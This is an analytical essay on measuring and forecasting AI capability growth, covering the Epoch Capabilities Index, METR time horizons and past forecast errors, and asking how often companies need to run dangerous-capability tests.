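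Some evidence also suggests that progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the scores of the best models and estimated from the data where the lines met. The bend came in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95 and just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. When they simulated steady progress, the method falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI later estimated growth at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards.

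Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test, fitting eight kinds of curve to early results and checking how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't settle its shape.

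An index based on WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that companies may not have trained models for WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the acceleration may not be general.

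### From a straight line to an exponential

When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. If C₀ is the index score at the start, g is the number of points gained per year and H₀ is the starting horizon, then after t years

index = C₀ + g·t

horizon = H₀ · 2^(g·t/5)

The first formula is a straight line and the second an exponential, and either can be calculated from the other. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or every 4.3 months. That happens to match METR's 131-day doubling time for models released since 2023. The fairer comparison is with models released since 2024, for which METR found a faster doubling time of 89 days.

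The resemblance comes partly from the method, since METR also uses a logistic link. METR's ability scores rise in a nearly straight line, which becomes an exponential when METR converts the scores into human time. Epoch could make a similar conversion by publishing 2^(ECI/5) instead of ECI. Its straight line would also become an exponential, and GPT-5 would score 16 times as high as Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 15% higher.

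The last column of the table is a check on how well the conversion works for individual models. It starts from GPT-5's horizon and assumes one doubling for every 5 points.

| Model | ECI | METR's horizon | Horizon calculated from ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 5.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 56 minutes | 44 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 94 minutes | 92 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 138 minutes | 138 minutes |
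| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 289 minutes | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | about 12 hours | 4.6 hours |

The conversion is quite accurate up to GPT-5 but gives less than half the measured horizon for the last two models. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have the same index score, yet Opus 4.5's horizon is twice as long. Changing the vertical axis can't explain this difference, because it would move both models by the same amount. A more likely reason is that METR's tasks are mostly software work. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than their general ability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which involves software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

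### Which comparisons need equal units

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts. A ratio scale, such as mass in kilograms, also has a true zero, so one value can be twice another. Celsius has no true zero, so 10°C is not twice as hot as 5°C.

In his August 2026 essay, Gregory Lewis argues that benchmark results put models in order but do not show how far apart they are in ability. To say that progress is speeding up, one has to compare the size of this year's gain with last year's, which requires an interval scale. The ECI's apparently equal intervals depend on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same link function, differing only in difficulty and slope. If each benchmark could have its own curve, the data would determine little more than the models' order.

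A small change to the scale removes the 2024 acceleration. The best models scored about 128 in April 2024, when growth rose from 8 to 15 points a year. If each point above 128 counted as 8/15 of a point, GPT-5 would score about 140 instead of 150, and Fable 5.2 about 153 instead of 174. The models would stay in the same order, but the trend would be 8 points a year throughout.

The benchmark scores can't easily rule this out. If all the results on a benchmark come from models above 128, the formula fits them exactly as well on the new scale, with a steeper slope. Distinguishing the two scales requires benchmarks with useful scores on both sides of 128, and the assumption that those scores follow a logistic curve.

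Lewis accepts, however, that a different link function would leave the broad shape of the chart much the same, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. He is more concerned that people design benchmarks around current models. In 2024, many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as models trained to do well in those areas. The index may therefore have shifted towards the strengths of the newest models, which would make their gains look larger.

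Lewis sees a similar problem in METR's data. About a quarter of its tasks are very short software actions from a separate collection, and progress seems to speed up around when models move beyond them to longer tasks. If harder tests separate models more sharply in both datasets, the agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence of an acceleration than it seems.

Lewis's own data give this explanation mixed support. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which fits his account. But steeper slopes don't make an acceleration false, because the formula already gives fewer ability points for the same gain in score when the slope is steeper. On the compressed scale, benchmarks above 128 would have slopes nearly twice as steep again. For progress to have been steady, newer benchmarks would then have to separate models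 almost three times as sharply as older ones. That is possible if their designers aimed them at a narrow range of ability, but it is a lot to assume. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Results from before and after 2024 on a wide-ranging test outside mathematics and programming would help decide the matter.

Giving every benchmark the same slope would make the unit easier to interpret, because a gain of 10 points would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. At present, it multiplies them by about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. But as Lewis points out, the unit would still measure success on benchmark questions, and ability in mathematics might not rise in proportion to success on mathematics questions.

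### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims about the models hold on any scale that ranks them in the same order, while others hold only if the scale has equal units or a true zero.

| Claim | Scale required |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 scored higher than GPT-6 Astra | Ordinal |
| The Chinese model GLM-5.1 passed GPT-5's score eight months after GPT-5's release | Ordinal, with calendar dates |
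| Progress in ability sped up in 2024 | Interval |
| One model is twice as capable as another | Ratio |

The delay between two models reaching the same score is useful because it measures progress in months, a familiar unit. Compressing the score scale would not change this delay.

A ratio scale for time doesn't provide a ratio scale for ability. Minutes have a true zero, so METR can say that Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's. But if horizons were proportional to ability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this implausible and suggests that horizons grow exponentially partly because the time people need may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty.

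Rankings also depend on the choice of benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same. A model's general score can also change after its release, because new results change the joint fit. Epoch later gave Astra 169, and its new statistical method probably explains only part of that increase.

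### Forecasting with an arbitrary unit

Forecasters can predict a result that people care about even with an imperfect unit of ability, as long as the index follows a steady trend and a known curve connects it to that result. Under Epoch's curves for the two benchmarks above, the score of 168 that the trend predicted for November corresponds to about 86% on WeirdML, and Fable 5.2's actual score of 174 corresponds to 91%. On ARC-AGI, both scores correspond to 99% or more. Missing by 6 index points would therefore have meant a small error on WeirdML and almost none on ARC-AGI.

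Someone using the compressed scale could make the same predictions by adjusting the trend and the benchmark curves to match. The choice of scale matters when a forecaster assumes that a straight trend on it will stay straight. Forecasters can check that assumption against later models, whether or not the unit measures true ability. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to the best models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models spread. Epoch's forecast for November 2026 was also too low, but the actual value fell within its stated range.

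The index predicts some results outside its own benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon using about 60% of the available models, then tested it on the rest. The R² on those remaining models was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Combining benchmarks seems to capture useful information that most single benchmarks miss.

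The connection to ordinary work is much less clear. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch's own tasks, including graphic design and planning research. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A forecaster can project the index to 180 or 190, but these results are too few to show what score a model would need to do the job.

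Lewis thinks it is better to measure particular effects in their own units, such as the number of cyberattacks. For AI as a whole, he considers economic data the least bad summary. The price people will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is.

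## Forecast errors and the safety tests that depend on forecasts

AI companies use forecasts to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities and how soon they will need safeguards. Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Some forecasters extended the right kind of line but got the slope wrong. Others missed a change in the shape of the curve, or relied on tests that were becoming too easy to measure the best models.

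### The MATH contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accurate probabilities. They predicted the highest accuracy any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the record at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and did not expect 50% until 2025. As Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the record in June 2022 was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, but the best model scored about 68%. They overestimated progress on one benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can cope with deliberately altered pictures.

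These forecasts were in percentage points, but the one for MATH was also far too low on a logit axis, where the actual gain was almost four times the forecast gain. The forecast missed because the record rose in an abrupt step. A single model, Google's Minerva, raised it from about 7% to 50%, and the result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

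Steinhardt then made forecasts for June 2023 by reasoning about specific improvements, such as larger models and better prompts. The outcomes were well within his range, at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, according to his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The Hypermind forecasters were again too low on MMLU. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

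### Choosing a slope for the time horizon

Forecasts of METR's time horizon usually extend a straight line on a log axis against release dates, so the main choice is the slope. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had thought the 50% horizon could plausibly reach eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained models much larger than GPT-4, yet he saw no very large jump. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days over the longer run. He suspected that o3 might have given a one-time boost, and forecast a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. He also cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%.

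At that rate, the horizon would have reached 40 hours in July 2027. In November 2026 the latest models were already finishing tasks that take people about a working week. If this corresponds to a horizon of 40 hours, models reached it about eight months earlier than forecast. Part of the error comes from a change in measurement. METR's revised task suite raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, equivalent to about three and a half months of progress at Greenblatt's slope. The rest comes from the slope, which he had set between the recent trend and the older one.

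Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar choice on 14 January 2026. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth looked faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and about 40 hours. The table starts from METR's estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and extends it at different slopes.

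| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 20 hours | METR's trend from 2019 to 2025 |
| 174 days | 24 hours | Cotra's median |
| 131 days | 40 hours | Trend since 2023, revised suite |
| 89 days | 110 hours | Trend since 2024, revised suite |

All four rows plot as straight lines on the same log axis. METR published the two faster doubling times about two weeks after Cotra's forecast. METR's original report had already mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months since 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that this estimate was based on only six models.

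By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the top is far beyond Cotra's 80th-percentile forecast for December, so the estimate alone couldn't show that her slope was wrong. She changed her mind mainly because Opus 4.6 could already do most of METR's longest software tasks, and her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

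Cotra also doubts that the trend line will keep its shape. A month of software work, unlike an hour of debugging, can usually be split into smaller pieces. If agents that can do 80-hour tasks could divide a year-long project among themselves, the measured horizon might go from weeks to years with little further gain in ability. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough could take two months.

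Her less formal predictions did somewhat better. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked ten milestones she had set in January and found that AI was reaching them roughly 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, but no AI was close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

### The wrong axis, or the wrong starting point

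Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most other forecasters were also too cautious. Superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. The largest error was on a question with no trend to extrapolate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026.

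Todd's own forecasts included FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 he predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says he underestimated progress because he had often assumed a rate halfway between the older trend and the faster one since 2024, and because he had misread the log axis. If progress is steady on a log axis, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

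Todd is right about the arithmetic, but for FrontierMath the choice of starting score mattered more than the choice of axis. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a best score of 2% at the end of 2024, or 24% if o3 is included, and 40.7% a year later. The next table extrapolates the 2025 gain for nine more months.

| Score at the end of 2024 | Linear forecast for September 2026 | Logit forecast for September 2026 |
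|---|---|---|
| 2% (without o3) | 70% | 91% |
| 24% (with o3) | 53% | 55% |

The logit forecast comes close to the actual 94% only if the trend includes the jump from o3. A forecaster who treated o3 as a one-time boost, which Greenblatt thought it might be, would have made a forecast that was far too low on either axis.

Epoch AI's results also show that "almost everyone" is too strong. They cover a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI, who made forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast was 40% on FrontierMath, which was almost exactly right, and 88% on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was 80.9%. The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity challenges, where the median forecast was 62% and the best model scored 82%. Some respondents had not extended the existing Cybench trend, and others had expected companies to avoid publishing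 high scores. The median respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. The Cybench and risk-rating questions are two of those that matter most for safety.

### When the pace itself changes

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts how capable AI models will be and how much AI speeds up AI research. Its forecasting model includes a feedback loop in which better AI produces faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes how a report from METR upset the group's forecasts in November.

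That report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), led the group to conclude that AI progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. With such a system, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. All of the forecasters now thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

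The new date still depends on which quantity they extend. A straight line through the models' estimated "research taste" (their judgement about which experiments to run) gives a date in the second half of 2027. An exponential curve through Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives February 2027.

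The group could not establish which of its assumptions had failed. If METR is right, the shape of the curve was probably wrong, because the feedback loop took hold earlier than the model predicted. But the measure could also be flawed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that METR's published figure comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figure shows that progress from October 2025 to October 2026 was about twice as fast as in the previous year, but that comparison holds only if the index has equal units. METR also had other evidence of a speed-up, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

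Doubling the pace of overall progress would require the research itself to speed up much more. If extra computing power and better algorithms used to contribute equally, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra puts the figure at two to three times. In a simple model where researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so she guesses that the speed-up is now about tenfold.

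### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Google DeepMind's safety strategy of April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, depends on an assumption it calls approximate continuity, which is that general abilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps. If this is true, a company can prepare for the abilities of the next few generations of models and leave more distant abilities until later.

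This assumption relates ability to inputs such as research effort, not to time. If AI takes over AI research, research effort could multiply within months. Ability would then leap when plotted against dates, even though it still rose smoothly with effort. DeepMind thinks there is a significant chance of this, and expects that AI would then have to do much of the safety work too.

DeepMind can tolerate some surprises. A model should not go from failing at a task to doing it reliably in one step, and surprises should be rare enough to handle with reasonable effort. Each surprise should also affect only a narrow ability, since a model that suddenly becomes good at one part of an attack may still fail at the others.

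Much of the evidence on sudden jumps comes from outside AI. A search through the history of technology found several jumps that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress, but they were rare. DeepMind argues that when thousands of people work on many parts of a problem, a breakthrough on one part seldom advances the whole very far. Within AI, performance on broad benchmarks has been fairly predictable, and jumps from chance to above 90% on single tasks have been rare. Of the arguments that future AI will be different, DeepMind takes most seriously the idea that reasoning might become coherent enough to unlock many abilities at once, but it thinks this is unlikely to have a large effect.

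DeepMind cites a study that forecast average scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. A company that expected a model to score 30% on a dangerous task and saw it score 50% would have badly misjudged its safeguards. An attacker also doesn't always need a model that succeeds 90% of the time, since repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate.

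Besides possible hindsight bias in choosing a smooth metric, DeepMind warns about elicitation, which means getting more out of an existing model. Most studies keep the surrounding software fixed while they vary scale, but new software with better tools or instructions can improve a model at little cost. If outsiders discover such a method for a released model, all its users could suddenly gain access to abilities that no safety test has covered. This can happen even if abilities improve smoothly with training compute, because the model's training compute hasn't changed.

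### When developers test again

In DeepMind's approach, developers choose a level of ability at which misuse becomes a danger and match it to a test score. They then prepare safeguards according to forecasts of when models will reach that score.

Early company policies also set intervals between tests. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests after every twofold increase. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of further fine-tuning. All three companies have since replaced these documents.

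By the estimates Ord accepted, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. At that rate, a twofold increase takes about three months, a fourfold one almost seven and a sixfold one almost nine. A time limit catches improvements in elicitation that a compute rule would miss. Developers can also set an early-warning score below the dangerous level and run fuller tests when a model reaches that score. This works only if models can't go from below the warning score to the dangerous level between two tests.

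A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its standard safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the dangerous thresholds. Judging that distance also requires a forecast. The current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and includes rules for the timing and outside review of Risk Reports. These reports explain why the company is continuing to develop and release models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

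One of Anthropic's thresholds now depends on the rate of progress. According to Cotra, a model meets it if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April after readers questioned the wording. The company has said it may meet the threshold imminently, while Cotra thinks METR's findings show it already has. Observing a change in the rate also takes time, because METR's comparison needed a full year of faster progress.

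### Six months between tests

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it rises 3.2-fold in the six months between two tests (6/3.6 = 1.67 doublings). If it doubles every seven months, it rises only 1.8-fold over the same period.

The following example uses METR's formula with b = 0.5 and a model that starts with a four-hour horizon. The percentages are success rates on tasks of different lengths.

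| Human time for the task | First test | Six months later, doubling every 7 months | Six months later, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 73% | 81% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 16 hours | 27% | 36% | 46% |
| 64 hours | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| 512 hours | 3% | 4% | 7% |

Suppose the company worries about one dangerous project that would take a person 512 hours (about three working months), and tests only whether the model can complete it at least once in five attempts. At the first test, the model has an 86% chance of failing all five. Six months later, even with the faster doubling, that chance is 71%. The company would probably record a failure both times, even though the horizon more than tripled between the tests.

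The average score on a graded test made up equally of the four shorter lengths would rise from 40% to 56% with the faster doubling, or to 49% with the slower one. With 100 tasks, chance typically moves each score by about four points, so the faster rise would usually be clear, but the slower one might not be. The test helps only if the shorter tasks need the same skills as the dangerous one.

Graded tests also stop measuring models well when the models become too capable for them. A 3.2-fold rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would give 38 hours, still within METR's range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In April 2026, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that METR's tasks would not show whether Claude Mythos was significantly better than Opus 4.6.

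### How large a margin?

The record of time-horizon forecasts partly supports the view that margins can be enough. Greenblatt's slope put a 40-hour horizon about eight months too late, and Cotra's January median was nearly six months late. A company that had prepared its safeguards a year before either forecast date would have been ready. Companies can also test more often as progress speeds up. With a 3.6-month doubling time, testing every three months limits the rise between tests to 1.8-fold, the same as testing every six months at the slower pace. If Naam is right that models do much worse on real work than on benchmarks, companies may have some extra time, although attackers can choose the tasks that suit a model best.

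But a one-year margin would not have covered the MATH forecast, which was about three years late, or Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, which was more than three years late. Most of the errors were in the same direction, so a margin has to correct for bias as well as random error. Companies most need forecasts of narrow abilities such as cyberattacks, where errors are less likely to average out across skills and one training run may succeed where another fails.

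A fixed interval between tests is weakest if the pace of progress doubles. The horizon would then double every 1.8 months and rise tenfold in six months. To keep the rise between tests at 1.8-fold, a company would have to test every six or seven weeks and finish any new safeguards in that time.
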